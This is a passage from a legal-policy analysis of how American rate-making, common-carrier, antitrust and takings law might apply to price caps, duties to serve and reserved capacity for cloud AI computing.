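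The justices held that a price may rest on representative costs for a class of sellers, even if it hurts those with high costs. Any price within a broad "zone of reasonableness" would stand. The producers argued that a company under a group price must be free either to leave the market or to seek an exception. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution always requires this, because the Commission had offered both. The Commission promised relief to a producer whose out-of-pocket expenses on a well exceeded its revenue. A producer would not qualify just because it failed to recover the cost of unsuccessful exploration or to earn the full 12 per cent.

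*Permian Basin* is the closest precedent for compute, since cloud providers, like the gas producers in that case, compete without franchises and have costs that are shared among several products. A regulator could follow it by using industry-wide costs to set two prices for each class of chip, a higher one for new data centres and a lower one for old ones.

### Cancelled reactors and leased telephone lines

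Two later cases tested how much of an investment a regulator can ignore. In 1967 two Pennsylvania power companies joined a plan to build seven nuclear units. The partners cancelled four of them in 1980, after the oil embargo and the Three Mile Island accident changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. An investigation found that the companies had acted prudently throughout. But a new state law barred them from charging customers for plants that were not "used and useful", so Duquesne Light could not recover about $35m and Pennsylvania Power could not recover nearly $10m.

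In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court found no taking. Excluding Duquesne's lost investment, which equalled 1.9 per cent of its rate base, cut the company's annual revenue allowance by 0.4 per cent. The company could still earn 11.64 per cent on a base of nearly $1.8bn, and neither utility in the case claimed that the loss threatened its finances. Chief Justice William Rehnquist refused to make Brandeis's method a constitutional requirement, just as Douglas had refused to require fair value.

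But the method a state uses determines much of the risk that a utility's investors bear. Rehnquist warned that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors paid for bad investments but never profited from good ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, added that courts might have to count every prudent investment when judging whether the outcome is confiscatory, even if the regulator's formula leaves some out.

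*Verizon* concerned a pricing formula that left out telephone companies' actual investment. The 1996 telecommunications law required established companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told states to base the lease prices on what each part would cost using the most efficient technology currently available, with switching centres kept in their existing locations. The established companies argued that this would necessarily confiscate their property. They put the cost of an efficient new network at $180bn and the plant on their balance sheets at $342bn.

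The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison between $180bn and $342bn because the first figure left out advanced services and the second left out depreciation. After depreciation, the plant was valued at only $166bn. More importantly, the companies had challenged a method without showing the Court any price it had produced. The FCC had also let states allow for faster depreciation and a higher cost of capital. Finally, regulators had not made the kind of switch between methods that worried Rehnquist, because the market for leasing parts of networks was new and nobody had promised investors that the old methods would apply to it.

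### Switching methods in year three

Neither *Duquesne* nor *Verizon* forbids a regulator from pricing AI chips at replacement cost. Whether it could cut the hypothetical cluster's rate from $2.34 to $1.60 depends on what the regulator did in the first two years and how much of the company's business the change affects.

Suppose the regulator had based the price on original cost in years one and two, then switched to replacement cost once chips became cheaper. The owner would have collected $232m above running costs before the switch and would collect $144m after it. The total of $376m is less than the cluster's $400m cost, so the owner would lose part of the investment and earn no return. Customers would have paid a price based on whichever cost was lower at the time. This is close to Rehnquist's warning, though he wrote of switching "back and forth", and the Supreme Court has never struck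 down a rate on this ground. The regulator's position would be stronger if it were also willing to let the price rise in a shortage. If replacement cost had risen by half, the same method would have given a price of $3.08.

A regulator that intended to use replacement cost from the beginning would have to allow higher prices at first. To reduce book value to $120m after two years, the price would have to cover $140m of depreciation each year, so it would be $3.42 in year one and $3.22 in year two. An owner who had received those prices would have little reason to object to $1.60 in year three.

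If the regulator first appeared in year three, the owner could not complain of a switch. *Verizon* suggests that investors in a newly regulated market can rely only on the ban on confiscatory rates. They would have to show that the total effect of the rates was unreasonable, and a company with fifty such clusters could not show that from the effect on one. But the state probably could not count profits from unrelated businesses. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not force a lumber company to run its railway at a loss because its lumber business made money. By the same reasoning, a state could not justify a ruinous price for cloud computing by citing Amazon's profits from retail or Google's from advertising.

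The owner would also have to show that the regulation, and not the market, caused the loss. If rivals with newer chips already rent out equivalent capacity for $1.60, the owner would lose the $120m even without the regulation. In *Market Street Railway v. Railroad Commission* (1945), a case about a failing San Francisco streetcar company, the Court held that due process does not require regulators to restore value that economic forces have destroyed.

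### Why compute is harder to price than gas

When the Commission regulated Hope, the two sides' geologists gave estimates of the remaining gas that differed by about one per cent. Nobody can predict the working life of an AI chip that well, because it depends on what designers release next. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Telephone regulators faced a milder version of this problem. In 1997, according to figures in *Verizon*, regulated local companies wrote off their equipment over an average of 14.4 years, and unregulated competitors over 7.4.

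The FCC sometimes avoided these arguments by using a price cap. The cap started from a cost-based price and fell by about 2 to 3 per cent a year to reflect rising productivity, with adjustments for inflation. In the example, a 3 per cent yearly cut would lower the price from $2.57 to $2.42 by year three, while the cost of equivalent new equipment had halved. A cap for compute would need a much larger annual cut, and the regulator would have to guess its size in advance.

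Computing capacity is also harder to standardize than gas. The Commission could adjust a gas price for heat content and impurities, but an hour on one chip may be worth several on another, and the ratio changes with the job, the memory and the network connecting the chips. Customers pay different prices for capacity they reserve for a year and capacity the provider may interrupt. A single cap per chip-hour would encourage providers to offer older chips or slower networks.

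The same buildings, power connections and engineers may serve rented machines, the provider's own AI models and its advertising business. The provider has some latitude in dividing these shared costs, and under price control it would want to assign as much as possible to the rented machines. In the Permian Basin, the Commission avoided a similar problem by using the cost of gas from gas-only wells, reasoning that gas found with oil could not cost more. Regulators of cloud computing might similarly use the costs of companies that only rent out AI chips, though those companies' borrowing costs are likely to be higher than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

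A utility with an exclusive franchise can usually recover a shortfall by raising its price because its customers have nowhere else to go, but a cloud provider's customers can switch to a competitor. If customers used the hypothetical cluster 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, a price of $2.57 would bring in $135m, which is $5m less than running costs and depreciation, leaving no return for the owner. Under *Bluefield* and *Hope*, the allowed return has to reflect that risk, so a return copied from an electric utility would probably be too low.

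Cloud providers could respond to a price cap by keeping their chips for their own models, sending new ones to another state, or no longer buying them. A cap close to the constitutional minimum might therefore reduce the supply it was meant to make affordable. Being free to withdraw also weakens an owner's claim that the cap is a taking. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld wartime rent control and found no taking, partly because the law did not require anyone to rent out an apartment.

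### New York's cap on broadband prices

New York has applied price controls to internet service. Its Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 requires providers to offer low-income households a basic connection for no more than $15 a month, or a faster one for no more than $20. Regulators can exempt providers with 20,000 customers or fewer. Trade associations sued, and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect.

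The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed that decision in April 2024 by two votes to one. The companies argued that the FCC had pre-empted state price rules in 2018 by putting broadband into a lightly regulated legal category. The majority held that Congress had given the FCC no power to set prices in that category, and that an agency without power to regulate prices could not stop a state from doing so. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, and the law took effect the next month. AT&T responded by withdrawing its wireless home internet service from the state.

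The Second Circuit did not decide whether $15 is confiscatory, because the companies had not made that argument. The argument would be difficult to win under *Hope* and *Duquesne*, because the cap covers one product for some households and a provider can earn its return from everyone else. The best precedent for a provider is *Northern Pacific Railway v. North Dakota* (1915), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not single out one commodity, coal, and make railways carry it for virtually no profit. It is unclear how much of that rule survived *Hope*. A state that required cloud providers to reserve a small, cheap allotment for universities or start-ups would face the same uncertainty, but a provider would struggle to show that the allotment endangered its business as a whole.

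### Medicare drug prices and the choice to withdraw

Drug companies have challenged a federal price programme as a taking. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older and disabled people, to negotiate prices for some of the drugs on which it spends most. The statute limits how much the agency can offer, as the Third Circuit explained in *Janssen Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Sec'y of HHS* (2025). A company that refuses to agree owes a tax that starts at 186 per cent of the drug's sale price and reaches 1,900 per cent after 270 days. The tax applies even to sales outside Medicare. To avoid it, a company must withdraw all its drugs, not only the one under negotiation, from two federal programmes that cover Medicare and Medicaid sales.

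Janssen and Bristol Myers Squibb argued that the government was seizing their drugs without fair payment. The Third Circuit ruled against them, with one judge dissenting. It held that the government obtained drugs only at prices the companies had accepted, and that a company that disliked the price could stop selling to the government. The companies argued that leaving was not a realistic choice, since federal programmes pay for almost half of the country's spending on prescription drugs. The court answered that "economic hardship is not equivalent to legal compulsion", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *J&J, Bristol Myers Lose Bid to Revive Suit Over Drug Price Talks* (2025).

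Other courts agreed. The companies relied on a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not coerce states by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money. According to Bullock's *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat*, two appeals courts held that this rule protects only states and that drug makers have no right to sell to the government at a price they choose. Bullock counts at least eighteen decisions against the industry. The Fifth Circuit, which is often receptive to business challenges, also upheld the programme against claims about due process, excessive fines and the separation of powers (Law360, *5th Circ. Upholds Drug Negotiations In Blow To Big Pharma*).

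On 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals by six drug companies challenging Medicare's negotiated drug prices. It gave no reasons, according to Fritze and Luhby (2026), in *Supreme Court rejects big pharma appeals challenging negotiated drug prices in Medicare*, and a refusal to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision. The first ten negotiated prices had taken effect in January. AstraZeneca told the justices that the negotiated price of its diabetes drug Farxiga was 68 per cent below list price.

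The companies have since turned to narrower arguments about which drugs the statute covers. AstraZeneca, for example, objected to a rule that groups drugs with the same active ingredient, which makes newer versions eligible sooner. In August 2026, courts in Maryland and Washington, D.C., also rejected these newer suits by AstraZeneca and Merck (Dunleavy, 2026, *Merck, AZ lawsuits against Medicare price negotiations swatted down*). In October, the industry's main lobbying group sued over a separate plan to tie American prices for drugs under another part of Medicare to prices abroad, an approach called "most favored nation" pricing (Kansteiner, 2026, *PhRMA launches new legal challenge as CMS brings 'most favored nation' pricing*).

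The Medicare rulings would protect a federal agency that offered to rent cloud capacity from providers only at a fixed price, because a provider could refuse and keep its private customers. They give less support to a cap on every rental in a state, because a provider could refuse only by leaving that state's rental market, although *Bowles* suggests that even this counts as a choice. If the state also ordered the provider to keep renting out its chips, participation would no longer be voluntary. A court would have to decide whether the price met the standard in *Hope*, and under *Brooks-Scanlon* the state could not make the provider operate at a loss.

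## Duties to serve all customers on equal terms

A price cap does not help a customer whom the provider refuses to serve. English and American law has long required certain businesses, known as common carriers, to accept every paying customer on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas et al., 2025) describes how railways served farmers and small firms at the full rate while secretly giving Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 per cent. In 1887 Congress required railways to publish their rates and keep them reasonable, and banned unjust discrimination. No federal statute places a similar duty on cloud providers.

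### Who counts as a common carrier

Courts and scholars disagree about which businesses owe the duty. The traditional test is whether a business holds itself out to the public. An English judge said in 1850 that a person whose business is offering to carry goods for everyone is a common carrier. American courts ask whether a company undertakes to serve people "indifferently", without choosing among them. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., added that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to serve and on what terms.

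Other lawyers look to market power, so that a company owes the duty because its customers have nowhere comparable to go. *Off the Rails*, a law-review article, argues that courts should discard this test and return to the two classes of business that the law treated as carriers before 1868 (*Off the Rails* calls them "twin tracks"). A legislature can also settle the matter by naming the carriers itself. Texas did so in 2021 for social media platforms with more than 50 million American users, which its statute called common carriers "by virtue of their market dominance", according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is Common Carriage a Good Framework for Social Media Platforms?*

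Cloud providers only partly meet the traditional test. Almost anyone can rent a small server at the list price, which looks like an offer to the public. But providers reserve the right to drop customers, and Amazon dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Providers also negotiate their largest AI contracts individually, which weighs against common-carrier status under the 1976 ruling. A company can also escape the duty by changing what it offers. *Justice Thomas's Misguided Concurrence on Platform Regulation* (Szóka and Barthold, 2021) cites two judges who upheld common-carrier rules for internet providers but wrote that the rules would not bind a provider that clearly told customers it was selling a filtered service.

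Ohio's attorney general tried to have Google's search engine declared a common carrier without new legislation. A trial judge rejected the claim in August 2025, and an appeals panel agreed in June 2026. The panel held that Google does not transport property and does not serve users indifferently (Koenig 2026, *Ohio Appeals Court Agrees*). It began by observing that the legislature had not addressed the question (Goldman 2026, *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*). Nie and colleagues think the cloud is a better candidate than search because providers can meter computing power and sell it to everyone in the same form. Their argument addresses indifferent service but not transport, and a company that stores and processes its customers' files does not obviously transport property either.

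A statute would avoid these difficulties, though in *Michigan Public Utilities Commission v. Duke* (1925) the Supreme Court held that Michigan could not turn a haulier who moved car bodies under private contracts into a common carrier merely by passing a law. That ruling relied on the old division between private and public businesses, which the Court abandoned nine years later in *Nebbia*. A company today would more likely argue that forced access takes its property or restricts its speech. In *Uncommon Carriage*, Reid (2024) doubts that common carriage is a coherent field. He separates three issues that the label tends to blur: who is a carrier, which rules a carrier must follow, and whether those rules violate the First Amendment.

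### Justice Thomas on digital platforms

Justice Clarence Thomas argued for extending carrier duties to digital companies in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ.* (2021). A lower court had held that President Trump violated critics' freedom of speech by blocking them on Twitter. By the time the justices acted, Trump had left office and Twitter had banned him, so they ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as moot. Thomas agreed, but wrote separately about private companies' power over what he called "information infrastructure".

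Justice Thomas found the phrase "of public concern", from the 1914 fire-insurance case, hardly helpful because it could describe almost anything. He found firmer precedent in the treatment of transport and communications networks. In 1894, for example, the Court had said that telegraph companies must serve all customers alike. He added that governments had sometimes given carriers favours in return, such as franchises that kept competitors out.

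Thomas considered the comparison strongest for platforms with a dominant market share. He judged market power by whether customers had comparable alternatives. In his example, the owner of a toll bridge has market power even though a traveller could avoid it by swimming the Charles River. He also said legislatures might instead treat platforms as public accommodations, like hotels, which must serve the public regardless of market share.

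No other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and it is not binding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms* describes it as a suggestion about what the law might become, since Thomas did not argue that platforms in general were already common carriers. Goldman, in *Deconstructing Justice Thomas' Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump*, objected that neither side had argued these points before the Court. He also denied that Google and Facebook were natural monopolies, where building a second network would waste resources, because a rival could win users with a different kind of product. Szóka and Barthold argued that social media companies openly reserve the right to remove posts and so do not offer to carry everything. They added that cable companies once had exclusive local franchises, but no government gives technology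 companies that protection today.

Thomas's point about comparable alternatives helps customers already tied to one cloud provider more than it helps new customers. A company whose software depends on Amazon's tools may find that Microsoft's cloud is no real substitute, while a new company can still choose among Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

### How data processing escaped carrier regulation

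The question of whether rented computing should be a utility dates from the 1960s, when engineers learned to divide a mainframe's time among many users connected by telephone line. Many expected a "computer utility" that would sell processing much as power companies sell electricity (Werbach 2011, *The Network Utility*). Economics seemed to favour a few giant installations. Under Grosch's law, a rule of thumb of the period, a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so a machine that cost twice as much did four times the work.

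A dispute over a stock-price service showed how the new services depended on the old carriers. Bunker Ramo sent share prices to terminals in brokers' offices, and in 1964 it developed a version that also let brokers trade and send each other messages. AT&T and Western Union refused to supply the lines, arguing that Bunker Ramo was now carrying messages, which only regulated carriers could do. Western Union then introduced an almost identical service. Bunker Ramo complained to the FCC but withdrew the new version before the agency ruled.

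The FCC opened an inquiry in 1966, later called Computer I, and decided in 1971 to leave data processing outside common carrier regulation. The commissioners reasoned that the business was competitive, since more than 800 service bureaus sold processing, over 5,000 firms sold spare computer time and a newcomer needed little capital. To keep telephone companies from dominating the market, the FCC let carriers enter it only through separate companies. AT&T could not enter at all, because a 1956 antitrust settlement confined it to regulated communications.

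In a second inquiry, which ended in 1980, the FCC distinguished "basic" services, which transmit information, from "enhanced" ones, which also process it. Congress adopted much the same division in 1996 under the names "telecommunications service" and "information service". Only a provider of telecommunications services is a common carrier.

Werbach credits the decision not to regulate data processing with helping the personal computer and the internet grow. But he argued in 2011 that the cloud had revived the computer utility and that the FCC should re-examine it. One of his examples was Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks from its servers in 2010. He proposed rules on interconnection, reliability, privacy and disclosure that would be lighter than full carrier regulation.

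The computing market no longer resembles the one the FCC described in 1971. A large data centre costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and three companies lead the market. But Congress has since written the agency's division into a statute, so the FCC cannot discard it just because computing has become more concentrated.

### The net neutrality decision of January 2025

Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking or discriminating against lawful content. Because such rules treat providers as common carriers, the FCC could impose them only if broadband was a telecommunications service under the 1996 definitions. The agency adopted that classification in 2015, dropped it in 2017 and restored it in April 2024. Courts accepted the first two changes under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

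The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, interpreted the statute for itself and struck down the rules. The statute defines an information service as the offering of a "capability" for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. The judges held that broadband companies offer such a capability when they connect customers to other companies' content, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. They saw no need to decide whether the major questions doctrine also barred the rules.

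A cloud provider fits the federal definition of an information service more easily than a broadband company does, since its main business is storing and processing information. If the FCC declared rented servers a telecommunications service, a court would almost certainly reject the order, so a federal duty to serve cloud customers would probably need a new statute. Congress could model it on a 2022 bill that would have added broadband to the definition of a telecommunications service.

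States may have more freedom, since the ruling on New York's broadband law let a state regulate where the FCC lacks the power to. Nie and colleagues want state utility commissions to enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and compatibility between clouds. States would still face constitutional limits on regulating interstate business.

### The essential-facilities claim

Antitrust law can impose a narrower duty to serve without a new statute. Even a monopolist may normally choose its customers, but lower courts have made an exception for essential facilities, which a competitor must use to stay in business.

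The idea goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railways had acquired the two railway bridges, the ferry company and the terminals at St. Louis, where twenty-four lines met. No other railway could enter or pass through the city without using them. The Supreme Court ordered the group to let competitors join as co-owners or use the facilities on equal terms.

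In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an electric utility had illegally used its transmission lines to protect its monopoly. Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere.

The federal appeals court in Chicago turned these rulings into a test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), after AT&T refused to connect a long-distance competitor to its local telephone networks. The competitor must prove that:

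1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. the competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denies the competitor its use;
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The Supreme Court cast doubt on the essential-facilities doctrine in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which a customer of a competing telephone company complained that Verizon was slow to fill its competitors' orders. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had never recognised the doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it. He warned that forced sharing could discourage both the owner and its competitors from investing. He added that judges would have to set prices and terms, which they are poorly suited to do, and that the negotiations could help competitors collude.

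Two parts of *Trinko* are less helpful to a cloud provider. Scalia wrote that an essential-facilities claim should fail where an agency can already order access, as regulators could with telephone networks. No American agency has that power over the cloud. He also distinguished *Otter Tail* because that company already sold other customers the service it refused to the towns, while Verizon leased parts of its network to competitors only because the 1996 law required it. A provider that rents servers to the public is closer to Otter Tail on this point.

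### A developer refused chips

Suppose a start-up that builds AI models asks a large cloud provider for 5,000 chips, and the provider, which sells its own models, gives them to a favoured partner instead. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) cites a Federal Trade Commission report of a similar case, in which one leading provider gave a start-up lower priority than a large AI partner for scarce chips.

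The start-up would struggle to show that the provider is a monopolist. Amazon, the largest provider, has 26 per cent of cloud revenue, and courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half of a market. The start-up could propose a narrower market, such as large connected clusters of the newest chips, but it would have to prove that other capacity was not a reasonable substitute. It could not combine the three leaders' shares, because the test is whether one company controls the market.

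Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips, is closer to being a monopolist. But the *MCI* test protects competitors, and a developer that only buys chips is a customer. A small cloud company would have a better claim because it competes with Nvidia, which has entered the cloud business. Nvidia would reply that Google and Amazon have designed their own chips, although a small company could hardly do the same.

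Duplication is also a problem for the claim against the cloud provider, because the start-up might be able to rent from Oracle, CoreWeave or another supplier even though it could not build a data centre in time. If the provider had offered the start-up chips at a later date or a higher price, the start-up would have to show that the offer amounted to a refusal.

During a shortage, the start-up would have the most trouble proving that the provider could feasibly serve it, so its legal claim would be weakest when it most needed chips. A bridge can often take another train, but a chip fully occupied by one training run cannot take on a second. A judge who ordered the provider to serve the start-up might therefore have to decide whose work to interrupt.

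Common carrier law offers one way to divide scarce resources among customers. When railways ran short of coal cars, they shared them among mines in proportion to each mine's capacity. The Illinois Central did not count the cars it sent to collect its own fuel toward a mine's share, so mines that supplied the railway received extra cars. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the company to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. A cloud regulator could similarly count the chips a provider assigned to its partners toward those partners' shares before dividing the rest.

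### The Vanderbilt proposal

Ramzanali wrote *How to Regulate the Cloud* for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group that published it in September 2025. He proposes a federal statute to correct five market failures:

- **Concentration.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the market by the figures he used.
- **Vertical integration.** The same companies supply, finance and compete with AI developers. Microsoft had invested nearly $14bn in OpenAI, and Amazon $8bn in Anthropic.
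- **Conglomerate effects.** Amazon reportedly made the launch of HBO Max on its Fire TV devices conditional on WarnerMedia extending its cloud contract.
- **Opaque pricing.** Providers privately offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount, and give start-ups free credits while they are deciding where to build.
- **Switching costs.** A customer who leaves must retrain staff, rewrite software and often pay to move its data out, though moving data in is free.

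The statute would forbid providers from discriminating among "similarly situated" customers who want a lawful and reasonable service. Providers could not prioritise favoured customers when capacity was short and would have to publish their policies on refusing service. The pricing rules would ban committed-spend discounts and free credits and require providers to disclose how they set prices. They would make prices more equal among customers without capping the general price of a chip-hour.

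A cloud provider also could not share an owner with a business that sells AI models, AI applications or other software that depends on the cloud. Google, for example, would have to separate its cloud from its Gemini models, and the two companies could not share staff or directors. To make switching easier, providers would have to let customers move their data out for free and within a reasonable time. An agency would also decide which kinds of product must work across different clouds.

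Congress has imposed this kind of separation before. In 1906 it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, chiefly coal. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1909 but read it to let a railway own shares in a coal company, which left much of the conflict of interest in place. Congress would need to define ownership carefully to avoid the same result with AI companies.

The proposal covers cloud providers of any size, but not companies that use their data centres only for themselves. Meta's in-house AI clusters would be exempt, as would a provider that stopped renting out its machines. Ramzanali accepts that such companies could still own both data centres and AI models, because he thinks private clouds do not distort the market enough to need new rules.

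### Rivals, growth and investment

The cloud market has become somewhat more open since Ramzanali wrote. The three leaders' combined share has slipped, SpaceX has entered, and TelecomTV put the sector's growth at 55 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. These changes weaken the claim that new customers have no alternatives, but they do little to help existing customers who are locked in.

Some of the new competitors also depend on the companies they are expected to challenge. CoreWeave's investors include Nvidia and OpenAI, and Microsoft is both a rival and a customer. Nvidia has also invested in Nebius, another specialised provider. A developer that leaves a large provider for one of these companies may still rent from a firm tied to its own competitors.

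Scalia's warning about investment applies most clearly to the proposed ban on committed-spend discounts. A provider can borrow more cheaply to build a data centre if customers have promised to use it, and a discount gives them a reason to promise. Railways and utilities built expensive networks under a duty to serve, but many had franchises that protected them from competition. Cloud providers would take on the duty without that protection. The ban's effect on investment might be small in a boom, when demand would fill new data centres anyway, and larger if demand fell.

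Applying the rules to every provider could also hurt the newcomers that regulators want to encourage. A small company would have to spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers, and it could not use free credits to win business from Amazon. Ramzanali notes, however, that small providers are less able to offer them anyway.

Equal treatment is also hard to define when products differ so much. *Common Carriage's Domain* accepts that carrier regulation has worked well for water, natural gas and electricity, but warns against extending it uncritically to other industries. Amazon alone lists more than 350 cloud products. A regulator would have to decide whether a laboratory that reserves 100,000 chips for three years is in the same position as a start-up that wants 500 for a week.

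The evidence is strongest for rules on switching cloud providers, because fees for moving data out are easy to observe and releasing a customer's data takes no computing capacity from anyone else. The evidence for a duty to share scarce chips is weaker while new suppliers are growing. Fully separating cloud businesses from AI model development would remove the provider's motive to favour its own models, but it would also break up companies whose cloud profits now pay for much of their AI investment.

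## When a rule takes property and the owner must be paid

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends this requirement to states, counties and cities. Providers may argue that a duty to serve customers takes their property because it gives other people the use of their machines. Landowners may argue the same about a ban on data centres because it stops them from installing machines on their land.

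A court first asks whether the rule lets the government or a third party occupy the property or take it away. If so, the government almost always has to pay the owner. If the rule only limits how owners use their property, the court considers how much they lost and why, and the government usually wins. The developers who sued over data-centre bans in 2026 object to limits on use, so they start at a disadvantage.

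### Cable boxes, raisins and union organisers

In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is always a taking, however little space it fills and however useful it is. The amount of space affects only how much the owner receives. A cable television company had run a thin cable across the roof of Jean Loretto's Manhattan apartment building and attached two small metal boxes. New York law required landlords to allow this, usually for a single payment of one dollar. The Court added that the case might have been different if the law had required landlords to install cable themselves, since they would then have owned the equipment and decided where to put it.

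The government must also pay when it takes movable goods. A federal programme to support raisin prices made growers set aside part of their crop without payment, and a committee sold the reserve elsewhere or gave it away. In the 2002–03 season, growers had to set aside 47 per cent. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the Department of Agriculture fined them about $480,000, the market value of the raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

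In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes, raisin growers who had challenged a programme requiring them to give the government part of their crop. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the argument that they could have avoided the programme by selling their grapes for wine, because selling raisins is not a privilege for which the government may demand part of the crop. He accepted that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much without being a physical taking.

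*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the rule to temporary access. California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Six justices held that this took the farms' right to keep people out. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that courts should judge temporary access by the more flexible test for regulations. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, listed several kinds of entry that still don't count as takings, including isolated trespasses and reasonable health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit.

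An owner who has let people in has a weaker claim to compensation. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), high-school students wanted to collect signatures in a Californian shopping centre that attracted about 25,000 visitors a day. The Supreme Court found no taking when California protected their right to do so, because the centre was open to the public and could still set reasonable rules about where and when people campaigned.

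In *FCC v. Florida Power Corp.* (1987), a power company rented space on its poles to cable companies, and the FCC cut the yearly rent from as much as $7.15 a pole to $1.79. The Court held that a tenant the owner invited is not an intruder, even if the government lowers the rent. It did not decide what would happen if the government stopped the owner from ending the lease.

In 1996, Congress required power companies to let cable companies use their poles. Three years later, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that this forced access was a taking, but that the law was valid because it provided for payment.

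### Hosting, reserved capacity and chip features

A law that made cloud providers run any paying customer's workload would probably not be a physical taking. Providers already rent machines to strangers, and their staff control the hardware that runs customers' software. Courts have also long enforced common-carrier duties without treating service to each new customer as a physical taking. A provider's best argument is that the law would stop it from dropping a customer, because *Florida Power* left open whether such a requirement is a taking.

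The claim would be stronger for a company that uses its clusters only for its own work. Forcing it to accept outside workloads would resemble *Cedar Point*, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether remote use of a processor counts as physical entry. A rule that let customers install their own servers would come closer to *Loretto*. In 1994, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside an FCC order requiring telephone companies to give competitors space for equipment in their exchanges. The judges thought the order was probably a taking and would not assume that Congress had authorised one without saying so.

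If forced hosting were a taking, the payment would depend on whether the provider's machines were busy. In *Alabama Power Co. v. FCC* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit held that a power company could claim only its added costs for an attachment unless the pole was full and either the company or someone else had a more valuable use for the space. By that reasoning, a provider with idle chips might receive little more than the cost of electricity and wear, while a provider with a waiting list could claim what the next customer would have paid.

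A law that reserved a fifth of every data centre for public researchers, free of charge, would resemble the raisin programme in *Horne*. An hour of computing cannot be stored, so an owner who gives the government exclusive use of a chip for that hour loses the hour's whole value. *Horne* therefore probably requires payment even though, as the government would object, the chips stay where they are and the owner keeps title to them. If researchers instead had to pay a reasonable price, the law would look more like a duty to serve combined with a price cap.

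A county might require the reserved share as a condition of a building permit. *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) require such a demand to be connected to the harm the building would cause and roughly proportional to it. The Supreme Court held in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) that this test also binds legislatures. A county could ask a company to pay for the water main its data centre needs, but giving a university computing time would not address the building's water use, noise or electricity demand. A county that offered a tax break in exchange for the computing time would face less legal risk, because the company could decline the offer.

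The government would rarely have to pay for requiring new chips to have a location or disabling feature, because the manufacturer would build the feature and the buyer would own it, much as landlords own the smoke detectors that safety codes require. A government-owned monitoring device installed in every data centre would be closer to the cable boxes in Loretto.

The owner's position changes if an official uses the feature to switch chips off, because the chips stay in the building but become useless. A court would probably treat this as a restriction on use, and owners of movable goods have less protection from such restrictions than landowners do. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when federal law barred traders from selling eagle feathers they already owned but let them keep or display them. A chip owner could reply that a disabled chip, unlike a feather,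 can't even be enjoyed as a display piece. This argument would be stronger if the owner had broken no rule, or if the law applied to chips bought before it passed.

### When a restriction on use becomes a taking

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is normally a taking. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in 1986. Two years later a state law barred him from building houses there, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless. The state could avoid paying only if older property or nuisance law had already prohibited the houses.

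Very few owners can meet the *Lucas* test, because land usually has some other use. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), a landowner claimed that wetlands rules had cut the value of his land from $3.15m to $200,000, a loss of about 94 per cent. The Court held that this was not a total loss and sent the case back for judges to apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978).

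The Penn Central company wanted to put an office tower of more than fifty storeys above Grand Central Terminal. A developer had agreed to pay at least $3m a year for the space once the tower was finished. New York had designated the station a landmark and refused permission. The Supreme Court found no taking, after considering:

- the economic impact on the owner;
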